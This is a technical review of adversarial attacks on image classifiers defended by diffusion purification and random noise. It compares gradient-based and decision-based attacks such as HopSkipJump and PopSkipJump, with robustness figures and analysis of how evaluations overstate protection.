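| Majority of 128 | 92.19% | 47.72% |

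Comparing 17.19% with 89.06% exaggerates what the attack achieved, because the clean figure comes from a single run. The second row comes from a shorter attack of 20 steps instead of 100, so repeated testing explains only part of the gap between the first two rows. The majority figures are the easiest to interpret because the same rule applies before and after the attack, and they give success rates of about 57% with ten votes and 48% with 128. DiffPure therefore has some robustness at this budget, but an attacker can defeat it on roughly half of the pictures it normally classifies correctly.

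### A purifier that lost almost everything

*DiffBreak* reports its largest fall in robust accuracy for MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. MimicDiffusion's original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 92.67% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Because the input affects the output only through guidance, an attack without guidance gradients gets no useful information. Guidance is itself a gradient, so the attacker has to differentiate through a gradient, which standard software does not do by default.

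The original near-zero attack success rate was mostly a failure of the attack. With the missing gradients restored, robust accuracy fell to 2.73%. Some of that fall came from the change to the harsh rule, with 128 copies tested at each step. But even with a majority vote over 128 copies, robust accuracy was only 25.78%, lower than DiffPure's 47.72% under the same rule.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, because random noise hides these less well than sharp changes to single pixels. It cut DiffPure's majority accuracy to about 3%. The attack has no L2 budget and is instead limited to a score of 0.05 on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people. Smooth changes can look slight but still be large in L2. For example, brightening a whole CIFAR-10 picture by ten grey levels is an L2 change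 of about 2.2, more than four times the usual budget of 0.5. The 3% figure therefore doesn't show how well DiffPure resists attacks within that budget. The other *DiffBreak* results above are all for L∞, which Kassis and colleagues chose because earlier attacks on purifiers had done best under it.

### Less to uncover at an L2 budget of 0.5

Wang and colleagues did test purifiers at L2. They argue that averaging gradients over random draws can mislead an attacker. Suppose half of the purification runs turn a cat into a dog when the attacker changes the ears, and the other half turn it into a frog when the attacker changes the background. An attacker who follows the average gradient spreads the budget over both changes and may fool neither half. Their attack, DiffHammer, targets the largest group of runs it can find that share a weakness. To save time, it computes gradients that are quick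 to obtain at all the purified pictures, combines them, and passes the result back through only one purification.

| Attack on DiffPure | Correct, average over runs | Correct in all 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer, L∞ 8/255 | 42.54% | 22.66% |
| PGD, L2 0.5 | 78.38% | 44.53% |
| DiffHammer, L2 0.5 | 74.49% | 41.41% |

The selective attack beat PGD by ten points on average under L∞, but by only four under L2. Wang and colleagues suggest that an L2 budget lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels where many runs share a weakness, so ordinary averaging weakens the attack less.

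Another, simpler reason is that a better attack can only add pictures that have an adversarial example within the budget and that the weaker attack missed, and there are fewer of these at a smaller budget. Liu and Wei's geometric model assumes that a perturbation causes an error when its component along one bad direction exceeds a threshold γ. An attack of length ε whose direction has a cosine similarity of c with the bad direction succeeds only if γ is below c × ε. A perfectly aimed attack succeeds whenever γ is below ε, so the weaker attack misses every picture with a threshold between the two. With a cosine of 0.17, roughly what they measured for averaged gradients, those thresholds run from 0.085 to 0.5 at the L2 budget and from 0.30 to 1.74 for a full-size L∞ perturbation, whose length is 1.74. The second range is about three and a half times as wide, so it probably contains more pictures.

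Even so, the budget of 0.5 was enough in Chen and colleagues' tests to reduce the accuracy of HybViT, an image classifier trained jointly with a diffusion model, from 95.90% to 0%. DiffPure's accuracy of 70% to 80% is therefore a large improvement on an unprotected classifier.

The L2 figures have also had less scrutiny. Kassis and colleagues' corrected code lowered DiffHammer's any-of-10 result under L∞ from 22.66% to 10.16%, but they give no figure for L2. The 74.49% in the table comes from the uncorrected code, so it may be several points too high. Randomness is already a weakness at this budget if an attacker can resubmit pictures, since fewer than half of the pictures survived every test.

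### Likelihood maximisation under exact gradients

Wang and colleagues also attacked the likelihood maximisation stage of the Robust Diffusion Classifier, placed in front of an ordinary network. Using BPDA, Chen and colleagues had measured this combination's robust accuracy as 71.68% under L∞ and 75.00% under L2, but their tests did not show whether the stage's random draws had removed the adversarial examples or made them harder to find. Wang and colleagues computed exact gradients through all five steps of the stage.

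| Attack on likelihood maximisation | Average accuracy, L∞ 8/255 | Average accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 55.27% | 75.02% |
| PGD with exact gradients | 17.99% | 72.91% |
| DiffHammer | 16.15% | 68.54% |

Under L∞, most of the apparent robustness came from gradients that BPDA approximated poorly. This weakens the case for BPDA as an adequate attack on the full Robust Diffusion Classifier, because Chen and colleagues' comparison with exact gradients covered only one step of likelihood maximisation. Their reported L∞ accuracy of 75.67% for this classifier may well be too high. Under L2, exact gradients and selective averaging lowered accuracy by only six and a half points, so the L2 figure of 82.03% is less suspect, though it could also fall somewhat.

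In the complete classifier, this stage is followed by a diffusion classifier, which Wang and colleagues did not attack. They conjecture that it provides most of the complete classifier's robustness, which is consistent with the plain diffusion classifier's 76.95% at the L2 budget.

### What protects a purified picture?

Researchers disagree about where the remaining robustness comes from. Yiming Liu and colleagues attribute most of it to randomness, which keeps an attacker from finding effective attack directions. When they gave the attacker the exact random draws DiffPure would use, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 16.8%, as Liu and Wei report.

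Liu and Wei obtained a similar result by fixing the random seed during both the attack and the test. At the L∞ budget, a purifier with noise up to step 100 kept 71.9% accuracy against PGD with fresh noise, 59.3% when the attacker averaged gradients, and 23.7% with fixed noise. They call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the rest to gradient masking. They consider averaging gradients a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against the average of many purifiers but is tested against a single one. The averaged perturbations had a correlation of only 0.17 with those made for the actual noise.

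They attribute the 23.7% to compression. With fixed noise, purification maps a small ball of images around the input to a smaller ball, so fewer of the images lie across a class boundary. They define the compression rate as the distance between two purified images divided by the distance between the two inputs.

| Noise up to step | Compression rate | Robust accuracy with fixed noise, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
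| 10 | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |

Other versions of the purifier fall on nearly the same curve, which is good evidence that compression matters. However, the rate describes only random perturbations. Liu and Wei find that purification largely preserves changes that turn one natural-looking picture into another, and an attacker can search for such changes.

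Their term "genuine robustness" is open to dispute. Fixed-noise accuracy measures robustness against an attacker who knows the noise in advance, but anyone attacking a deployed DiffPure must choose the perturbation before the defence draws its noise. Suppose there are ten equally likely sets of noise, each vulnerable to a different perturbation. An attacker who knows the noise always succeeds, while one facing fresh noise succeeds one time in ten, so the classifier is right on 90% of single runs and nearly always under a large majority vote. That protection would be real, although an attacker with ten tries would still succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

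The measured robustness seems to be a mixture of masking and real protection. Better attacks on purifiers that still drew fresh noise lowered accuracy from about 70% to about 45%, so about 25 points of the early figure were certainly masking. The remaining gap between 45% and the fixed-noise results of around 20% may be real protection against an attacker with one try, or masking that nobody has yet overcome.

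Kassis and colleagues argue instead that the diffusion model is the weak point, since it is a neural network and an attacker can steer it. They prove that following the classifier's gradient back through the purifier amounts to shifting the distribution of purified pictures towards ones the classifier mislabels. This refutes the idea that purification always returns a harmless natural picture. But the theorem does not establish how far a perturbation of a given size can shift the distribution, so the case that DiffPure is weak rests on their experiments.

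Chen and colleagues blame the classifier behind the purifier. They observed that adversarial examples could not make DiffPure's diffusion model produce a picture of another class, but some of the perturbation survived purification, and the ordinary classifier was vulnerable to it. If they are right, a more robust classifier should solve the problem. Lee and Kim tried an adversarially trained one that had 69.03% robust accuracy at the L∞ budget by itself. Purification up to step 100 lowered this to 58.24%, and purification up to step 200 to 52.97%. Wang and colleagues also found that purification usually weakened such classifiers. A vulnerable classifier therefore can't be the whole explanation, although these classifiers were not trained on purified pictures and may have handled them badly.

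Diffusion classifiers don't have the ordinary classifier network that purification uses as its last step. They therefore avoid purification's main weakness if it lies in that network, but share it if attackers mainly exploit errors in the diffusion model.

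## How does a decision-based attack find a small perturbation?

Most of the problems in the attacks on purification came from gradients, which were either computed incorrectly by the code or obscured by noise from the random draws. A decision-based attack avoids both problems because it uses only the predicted labels. A saturated softmax doesn't affect it either, since saturation leaves the labels unchanged. However, the attack needs thousands of queries per image.

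### Starting from a misclassified picture

A decision-based attack starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original, and then reduces the difference while keeping the label wrong. For an untargeted attack, the starting picture is usually random pixels. A gradient attack starts at the original and searches outwards, but this rarely works when the attacker sees only labels, because almost every small change leaves the label as it was. A decision-based attacker has an adversarial example throughout, but it may be much too far from the original to fit the L2 budget.

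*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack to work well on deep networks and natural images. Each step moves the picture in a random direction while keeping its distance from the original constant, then moves it slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the new picture only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts the length of the random move so that about half of these moves keep the wrong label. Close to a nearly flat boundary, half of the random moves should do so, and a much lower share means that the moves are too long.

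With enough queries, this random walk matched the gradient attacks of its day. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Brendel and colleagues' results convert to a median L2 distance of about 0.13, compared with 0.13 for the gradient attack DeepFool and 0.15 for Carlini and Wagner's. But the walk is slow because the discarded moves provide almost no information.

### The three steps of HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those wasted answers. Near the boundary, each label shows which side a picture lies on, and many labels together show which way the boundary faces. The attack, HopSkipJump, repeats three steps.

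The first is a binary search along the straight line between the misclassified picture and the original. The attack submits the midpoint, which replaces the misclassified end if its label is wrong and the correct end otherwise. Each query halves the interval. In 3,072 dimensions, the attack stops when the interval is about 1/170,000 of its starting length, which takes 18 queries, and keeps the misclassified end.

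The second step estimates the direction that leads most directly from the boundary into the wrong class. The attack draws B random directions u_b of length 1, moves the picture a tiny distance δ along each, and records φ_b = +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is

ĝ = (1/(B − 1)) Σ_b (φ_b − φ̄) u_b,

where φ̄ is the average answer. Directions that lead into the wrong class count positively and the others negatively. Subtracting the average reduces the random error when the picture lies slightly off the boundary and one answer is more common than the other. The first round uses 100 of these probes, and round t uses 100√t.

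The probes are short, with δ set to 1/3,072 of the current distance from the original. At a distance of 0.5, a probe has an L2 length of 0.00016, while changing one colour value by a single grey level has a length of 0.004. The attack in this form therefore needs a classifier that accepts fractions of a grey level, as research code usually does. The classifier must also always give the same picture the same label.

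In the third step, the attack moves the picture along ĝ, deeper into the wrong class. It first tries a move as long as the current distance divided by √t, then halves the length until the label is wrong. The next round begins with another binary search towards the original. The third step may take the picture further from the original, but the new line back usually crosses the boundary at a closer point than before.

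Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that, with two classes, a smooth boundary and exact gradients, this process converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. Another part of the boundary may be closer, so even with unlimited queries the attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation.

### Estimating a direction in 3,072 dimensions

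A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to the one the attacker wants, and the cosine of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about 0.014. The label returned for each probe gives the sign of that cosine, so the attack can flip any direction that points the wrong way. When n probes are added together, the sum's component along the wanted direction grows in proportion to n, while the other 3,071 components partly cancel and grow only in proportion to √n. The estimate therefore improves with the square root of the number of queries, at least at first.

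Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give an approximate formula for the expected cosine:

E[cos] ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(n α²)).

Here d is the number of dimensions, and α² is 2/π, or about 0.64, when the classifier is deterministic and the picture is exactly on the boundary. With d = 3,072 and n = 100, the fraction is 3,071/63.7, or about 48, so the cosine is about 1/√49, or 0.14.

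An invented example shows how much this accuracy matters. Suppose the boundary is flat and 0.3 from the original, and the attack has reached a point on the boundary that is 5 from the original. It takes a first step of length 5, then searches back towards the original.

| Probes | Expected cosine | Angle from the right direction | Distance after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.14 | 82° | 2.1 |
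| 1,000 | 0.41 | 66° | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.82 | 35° | 0.49 |
| Exact direction | 1 | 0° | 0.41 |

A hundred probes give a direction only eight degrees better than a useless one, but that is enough to more than halve the distance. Several rough steps therefore work better than one accurate step. HopSkipJump's schedule allows five rounds with 1,000 queries, which bring the distance in this example down to about 0.8. With 10,000 queries, it allows about 26 rounds. The last round uses about 510 probes and has an expected cosine of 0.31, so the attack stays far below the 0.82 it would get by using all its queries on a single estimate.

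In the same example, the distance falls below 0.5 only after a little over 3,000 queries. A researcher who stops the attack at 1,000 queries and applies the usual L2 budget of 0.5 would record a failure, even though an adversarial example exists at distance 0.3. If every test picture were like this one, the attack success rate against this undefended classifier would be 0% at 1,000 queries and 100% at 4,000.

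### Distance against queries on real networks

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright measured this effect on 1,000 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the median L2 distance of untargeted adversarial examples for an undefended ResNet. The Opt attack searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest to the original image.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
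|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

With an L2 budget of 0.5 and 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeds on more than half of the images and the Boundary Attack on fewer than half. With 20,000 queries, all three attacks succeed on more than half. Results were similar for a second undefended network, a DenseNet, on which HopSkipJump's median perturbations were 0.48, 0.18 and 0.12.

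The same group also tested three defences on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With 1,000 queries, the Boundary Attack produced no adversarial examples within the distances tested. One of these defences was defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner had already broken completely. With many more queries, the Boundary Attack did about as well under L2 as the best attacks with access to gradients. HopSkipJump needed only 2,000 queries to succeed on 91% of images on the distilled network, at an L2 distance of 3.0. (MNIST budgets are much larger than those for CIFAR-10.)

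On an adversarially trained MNIST network, by contrast, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images at an L∞ distance of 0.3 after 50,000 queries. A standard gradient attack succeeded on 7.4%. A low success rate is much better evidence of robustness when it stays low after 50,000 queries and is close to the rate from a different kind of attack.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several attacks on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, at 1,000 queries on 200 images. HopSkipJump succeeded on 4.5% of the images, and the paper's own method, DPAttack, succeeded on 22.5%. The perturbation limit is presumably in L∞, because the comparison includes attacks designed only for that norm, so the percentages don't carry over to an L2 budget of 0.5. But the fivefold difference between two attacks on the same network shows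 how much a low success rate can depend on the attack.

Some of that difference may come from how Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran HopSkipJump. On an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with an L∞ limit of 0.05, they report that HopSkipJump succeeded on 20.5% of images after 1,000 queries and 21.0% after 5,000, compared with 97.5% and 100% for DPAttack. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright earlier measured a median L∞ distance of 0.017 for HopSkipJump on a 50-layer ResNet after 5,000 queries, so with a limit of 0.05 it would have succeeded on more than half of their images. The two groups used different images and possibly different weights, but a success rate that stops rising at 21% on an undefended network suggests that the attack was not working properly, and HopSkipJump alone would have made this network look fairly robust.

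Given these differences, a single success rate at a single query limit is hard to interpret. If the success rate is still rising when the queries run out, the final value mainly reflects the limit. Dong and colleagues tested 15 attacks on 16 defences and found that the ranking of two defences could change with the perturbation budget or the number of attack iterations. They recommend plotting accuracy against both.

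### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 have gained

Newer attacks mostly reach short distances with fewer queries. Several search for the best direction from the original image instead of following the boundary. They define f(θ) as the distance along direction θ at which the label first becomes wrong, and try to make f(θ) as small as possible. Finding f(θ) exactly takes a binary search, but a single query can show whether a slightly different direction is better. The attack queries the point at distance f(θ) along the new direction. If the label there is wrong, the boundary in that direction is no further away.

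In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum to this search, so that each estimate also draws on the progress of earlier steps. They call this method ARS-OPT. A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from substitute models. The table shows mean L2 distances for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, an undefended ImageNet network. Sign-OPT is the older direction search without momentum.

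| Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT in a smaller search space | 25.02 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT with two substitute models | 9.91 | 3.05 |

These distances are larger than those for CIFAR-10 partly because the images have 268,203 values instead of 3,072. On this network, momentum alone gained nothing over Sign-OPT by 10,000 queries, though it helped on a second network. The large gains came from the smaller search space and the substitute models, and earlier attacks had already used each of them. QEBA, a 2020 version of HopSkipJump with a smaller search space, reached a distance of 3.66 at 10,000 queries. Prior-OPT, an earlier method with the same two substitute models, reached 3.12. PARS-OPT's advantage over Prior-OPT is clearer at 2,000 queries, where its distance is 9.91 and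 Prior-OPT's is 13.42.

The cosine formula explains why a smaller search space helps. ARS-OPT can draw its probes from a space of 9,408 dimensions, which raises the expected cosine for 200 probes from about 0.02 to 0.12, provided the space contains good directions. CIFAR-10 pictures already have fewer dimensions than that, so there is less to gain. Xu and colleagues get another small improvement by making the probes perpendicular to each other, so that they don't partly repeat the same measurement. By their formula, 1,000 such probes in 3,072 dimensions give a typical cosine of 0.46 instead of 0.41.

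Substitute models may help less against a diffusion classifier, since perturbations made for an ordinary network often fail against one. PARS-OPT tests the direction from each substitute on the target and weights it by the result, so a poor substitute wastes queries but shouldn't send the search the wrong way for long. Another diffusion classifier, such as a faster one with fewer noise levels, might be a better substitute.

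Other recent work has less bearing on small L2 budgets. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues) compares two directions by trying both at the same distance, and if only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better. This takes about four queries on average and avoids locating either boundary exactly, but the attack is for L∞. DPAttack, also tested mainly under L∞, chooses its first direction from the frequencies in the picture, without using any queries. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) searches among the compressed codes of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and rebuilds it. The attack adds the difference between two rebuilt pictures to the original, so the autoencoder's rebuilding errors largely cancel.

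The success rates in these papers also depend on the L2 distance they allow. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the distance is below √(0.001 × d). For a CIFAR-10 image that is 1.75, three and a half times the usual budget of 0.5. An attack could score close to 100% at 1.75 and close to zero at 0.5.

### The cost against a diffusion classifier

Ten thousand queries take little compute against an ordinary network, which runs once per query, but they require ten million network evaluations per picture against the multi-head diffusion classifier. The table extends this to 512 pictures, the number used in the main evaluations of diffusion classifiers. The last column assumes a graphics card that runs 1,000 evaluations per second.

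| Version of the classifier | Evaluations per query | Per picture, 10,000 queries | 512 pictures | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight noise levels, ten labels | 80 | 800,000 | 410 million | 5 days |
| 1,000 noise levels, multi-head | 1,000 | 10 million | 5.1 billion | 59 days |
| 1,000 noise levels, ten labels | 10,000 | 100 million | 51 billion | 1.6 years |

Several cards can share the work, and HopSkipJump can submit all the probes of one round together. The total is still large, so a research group might be tempted to cut the attack to 1,000 queries, which would reduce 59 days to six. On the undefended ResNet, HopSkipJump's median distance after 1,000 queries was 0.56, so the attack would have failed on more than half of the images at a budget of 0.5 or less. The same result on a diffusion classifier would therefore not show that it was more robust than that ResNet.

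A white-box attack is much faster than a decision-based one. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as long as a prediction, so 100 gradient steps take about as long as 300 queries, in which HopSkipJump can complete only two rounds. For anyone who has the weights of a diffusion classifier, a decision-based attack is therefore a slow way to look for adversarial examples, and is mainly useful for checking whether the gradients were misleading.

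The attack could use less computation by first targeting the version with eight noise levels, then testing the resulting pictures on the full classifier. Some would probably fail to fool it, since the two versions have slightly different boundaries, but the attack could continue on the full classifier from the pictures that succeeded. Because these would already be close to the original, it would skip most of the early rounds.

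### No direct test on CIFAR-10

The main studies of diffusion classifiers do not appear to report a decision-based attack on CIFAR-10 under an L2 limit, although a less prominent test may exist. There are therefore no established figures for how the perturbation shrinks with more queries to such a classifier, or for how many queries would bring it within the limit.

Results from AutoAttack do not fill this gap. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?*, for example, describes its experiments as including both black-box and white-box attacks, but the black-box part comes from AutoAttack, run on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images. AutoAttack's only gradient-free member, the Square attack, needs the classifier's scores because it keeps random changes that lower the confidence in the correct label. If that confidence has rounded to exactly 1, the Square attack may be unable to distinguish a useful change from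 a useless one, but a decision-based attack would be unaffected. The combined AutoAttack result also doesn't show on how many images the Square attack alone would have fooled the classifier.

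## Why do random answers defeat decision-based attacks, and is that robustness?

HopSkipJump works properly only if the same picture always gets the same label. A classifier that draws fresh noise for every query breaks this condition, and a few random labels are enough to ruin the attack. The attack success rate then falls, even if the underlying network is just as vulnerable.

### One wrong answer in a binary search

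If 5% of the labels are random, the chance that all 18 queries in a CIFAR-10 binary search get the right label is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%. The search can't recover from a wrong answer, because it discards half of the remaining line after each query and never returns to the discarded half.

Suppose the original is a cat, the misclassified picture is 5.0 away, and the boundary crosses the line between them at 2.0. The first query, at 2.5, returns a wrong label, as it should. The second, at 1.25, should return "cat". If it returns a random wrong label instead, the search keeps the interval from 0 to 1.25, where every picture is really classified as a cat. The other 16 queries close in on 1.25, and the attack continues from a picture that isn't adversarial.

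The opposite mistake does less harm. If the first query had returned "cat" by chance, the search would have ended at 2.5, which is farther away than necessary but still misclassified. This mistake is also rarer in an untargeted attack, because with ten classes, a random label that replaces a wrong one is the original label only one time in nine.

A false boundary point makes the later steps go wrong too. Nearly all the probes around it return "cat", so they give almost no information about direction. The attack then shortens its next move until it gets a wrong label, which will eventually happen by chance. It can finish with a very short perturbation that fails when someone submits the picture again. The evaluation program will record a success if it relies on the last answer the attack received, but a failure if it tests the picture again.

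### Probes too short for a blurred boundary

Random flips do much less harm to the direction estimate. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula, the attack needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes for the same accuracy if each answer is wrong with probability ε. That is 23% more at an error rate of 5%, and four times as many at 25%.

A blurred boundary hurts the attack far more. In many random classifiers, the chance of a wrong label rises gradually as the picture moves across the boundary. At a distance of 0.5, HopSkipJump's probes are only 0.00016 long. If the chance of a wrong label rose evenly from 0% to 100% over an L2 distance of 0.1, a probe pointing straight across the boundary would change that chance by 0.16 percentage points. A random probe points almost entirely along the boundary, so it would typically change the chance by about 0.003 points, and each answer would be practically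 a coin toss. By the same formula, HopSkipJump would then need about 18 billion probes to match the accuracy of 100 probes on a deterministic classifier.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright had good reason to use such short probes, because they proved that the bias from a curved boundary shrinks with the square of the probe length, and a deterministic classifier's output is reliable however short the probe is.

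### An attack built for noise

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues designed PopSkipJump to deal with both problems. It assumes that the chance of getting the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the search line:

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · S(s(x − z)).

Here z is the position of the boundary, s is the steepness of the curve, ε is the error rate far from the boundary, and S rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The attack starts by treating all values of z, s and ε on a grid as equally likely. It then submits the picture whose label should be most informative, updates the probabilities by Bayes' theorem, and repeats. A misleading label shifts the probabilities, but later labels can shift them back. The search stops when ten more queries would save no more than ten probes in the next step.

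PopSkipJump also uses the fitted curve to calculate how many probes it needs to match HopSkipJump's expected cosine on a deterministic classifier. At a distance of 0.5, its probes have a length of 0.28, about 1,700 times that of HopSkipJump's, which reduces the 18 billion probes in the example above to about 6,400. The extra length does little harm, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues could lengthen HopSkipJump's probes by several orders of magnitude on deterministic networks with hardly any effect on its results. The exact number of probes seems to matter less. Using up to five times HopSkipJump's usual number made little difference for the same total number of queries, and they concede that their formula for the number of probes may not be essential.

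To test the attack, they replaced a share of an MNIST network's labels with random ones. The table gives the median size of the perturbations, as L2 lengths divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The third column is a calculation of how many binary searches would contain no wrong answer, if every random label counts as wrong. (An MNIST search takes 15 queries.)

| Random labels | HopSkipJump's votes per query | Searches with no wrong answer | HopSkipJump | PopSkipJump |
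|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 3 | 90% | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 3 | 65% | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 1 | 46% | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 1 | 21% | 0.036 | 0.006 |

HopSkipJump's perturbations grow steadily as more of its binary searches go wrong, which fits the search being its main weakness here. Only the labels were random, so the network's boundary never moved, and PopSkipJump still found perturbations of 0.006. HopSkipJump's sixfold increase was therefore entirely a failure of the attack. PopSkipJump's median number of queries rose only from 14,270 to 17,931, while HopSkipJump with three votes per query needed more than 40,000. The older Boundary Attack did even worse, with its median perturbation growing 34-fold at 5% random labels, and three votes per query didn't help.

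For every result, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the network's true probabilities to find the point on the line from the original picture where the correct and adversarial labels are equally likely. They measured the distance to that point, so these distances don't depend on lucky answers.

The PopSkipJump paper then tested four other kinds of randomness on MNIST and CIFAR-10: drawing the label at random from the network's probabilities, switching off random parts of the network (dropout), adding Gaussian noise to the input, and cropping and resizing the picture at random. Other researchers had proposed several of these as defences. At every noise level, PopSkipJump found perturbations about as short as those HopSkipJump found on the same network without randomness, so the randomness added almost no robustness. It did make the attack need more queries, and at high noise levels the attack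 could need a million for one picture.

### The case for adding noise

Some researchers add noise specifically to disrupt such attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) proposed Small Noise Defense, which adds Gaussian noise to each input before an ordinary network classifies it. With a standard deviation σ of 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy fell only from 91.34% to 90.57%. The table gives attack success rates on 1,000 correctly classified pictures, with an L2 budget of 1.0. GeoDA is a decision-based attack that treats the boundary as nearly flat.

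| Attack | No noise, 10,000 queries | σ = 0.001, 2,000 queries | σ = 0.001, 10,000 queries | σ = 0.01, 2,000 queries | σ = 0.01, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 84.6% | 33.0% | 61.3% | 14.0% | 20.0% |
| Sign-OPT | 91.2% | 20.6% | 23.4% | 21.7% | 22.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 89.2% | 48.1% | 81.9% | 16.5% | 22.7% |
| GeoDA | 76.5% | 11.7% | 12.2% | 12.0% | 12.4% |

The weaker noise mostly delayed HopSkipJump, whose success rate was still climbing at 10,000 queries. Under the stronger noise, its success rate reached only 31.0%, even with 200,000 queries.

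This noise changed the label of an unmodified picture only 2.1% of the time, but it did so for 18.9% of HopSkipJump's queries, because those lie close to the decision boundary. A classifier that labels clean pictures consistently may therefore still give an attacker inconsistent answers.

Byun and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of HopSkipJump that submits each picture several times and takes the majority label. With 20 votes per query, its success rate was 34.0% after 100,000 total queries and 46.6% after 200,000. They conclude that voting needs too many queries to be much use. But the success rate was still rising fast when they stopped, so the 46.6% figure reflects the query limit more than the classifier's robustness.

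The adaptive attack by Byun and colleagues also seems to have kept the short probes. They argued that longer probes could make the direction estimate worse, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that longer probes dramatically improved HopSkipJump under noise. Byun and colleagues also found that with 20 votes, noise changed the label on 41.0% of queries instead of 18.9%, and they take this as further support for the defence. More likely, voting kept the attack closer to the boundary, where noise should change about half of all labels.

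*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) studied the same idea, mainly for score-based attacks. In its theory, the defence depends on the ratio of the defender's noise ν to the attacker's probe size μ. The upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², so noise ten times as large as the probes raises the bound about 230-fold compared with no noise. An attacker can lower the ratio by using larger probes. When noise and probe size were both 0.01, the NES attack, which estimates gradients from scores, almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues therefore say that earlier work, including that of Byun and colleagues, overestimated the protection small noise gives.

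Larger probes help only up to a point, because the gradient estimate eventually gets worse. Qin and colleagues recommend adding more noise than an attacker can match, after training the network on noisy pictures so that it stays accurate. They also tested attackers who average several answers, under an L∞ limit of 0.05. Averaging ten answers raised the Square attack's success rate from 69.9% to 87.9% with the query limit unchanged at 10,000. It raised the rate for NES from 51.6% to 65.8%, but with ten times as many queries allowed. Noise worked better when combined with adversarial training, cutting the Square attack's success rate from 50.1% to 27.0% even after Qin and colleagues tuned the attack's settings.

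The same noise can also affect some attacks much more than others. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) added noise to a network's output scores on CIFAR-10. The average success rate of existing label-only attacks fell from 84% to 41%, while an attack designed for random answers still succeeded 93% of the time.

### Higher cost or fewer adversarial examples?

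A defence can make adversarial examples harder to find, or it can reduce the number that exist within the L2 budget. Both lower an attack's measured success rate, but an attacker with more queries or a better method can get past a defence that only makes the search harder.

Small noise seems mostly to make the attack's search harder. Randomised smoothing proves some robustness for a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, but with σ = 0.01 and 10,000 votes the certified radius can't exceed about 0.03. Byun and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1.0, more than 30 times as large.

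A rough calculation suggests that adversarial examples remain well within that budget. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 along any one direction. If the boundary is flat, a picture 0.03 beyond it is three standard deviations away and gets the wrong label 99.9% of the time. HopSkipJump's median perturbation on an undefended CIFAR-10 network was 0.13, so a perturbation of about 0.16 should usually be enough against the noisy version. Real boundaries curve, so the true figure may differ. Byun and colleagues say that such small noise does not stop white-box attacks, and they don't expect it to stop perturbations made on a substitute model.

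Making the search harder can still be useful for an online service. According to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, 10,000 queries take less than six minutes and a million take more than nine hours, during which the service might notice the stream of nearly identical pictures. But an attacker who obtains the weights doesn't need the service. Reported robust accuracy within an L2 budget is a claim about which perturbations exist, and the difficulty of finding them doesn't support it.

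### Two kinds of diffusion defence, two kinds of randomness

The output of diffusion purification varies widely for the same image. When Liu and Wei purified one CIFAR-10 image repeatedly, the results were on average about 3.3 from their centre. That is about 20,000 times the length of HopSkipJump's probes when the attack is 0.5 from the original image, so the random variation hides a probe's effect.

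A purifier's chance errors can also raise an attack's measured success rate. *Keep It Real* (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD against a purifier on 64 images that it had first classified correctly, and estimated the worst-case robustness at 14.1%. The paper warns that such errors make attack success rates hard to compare across defences.

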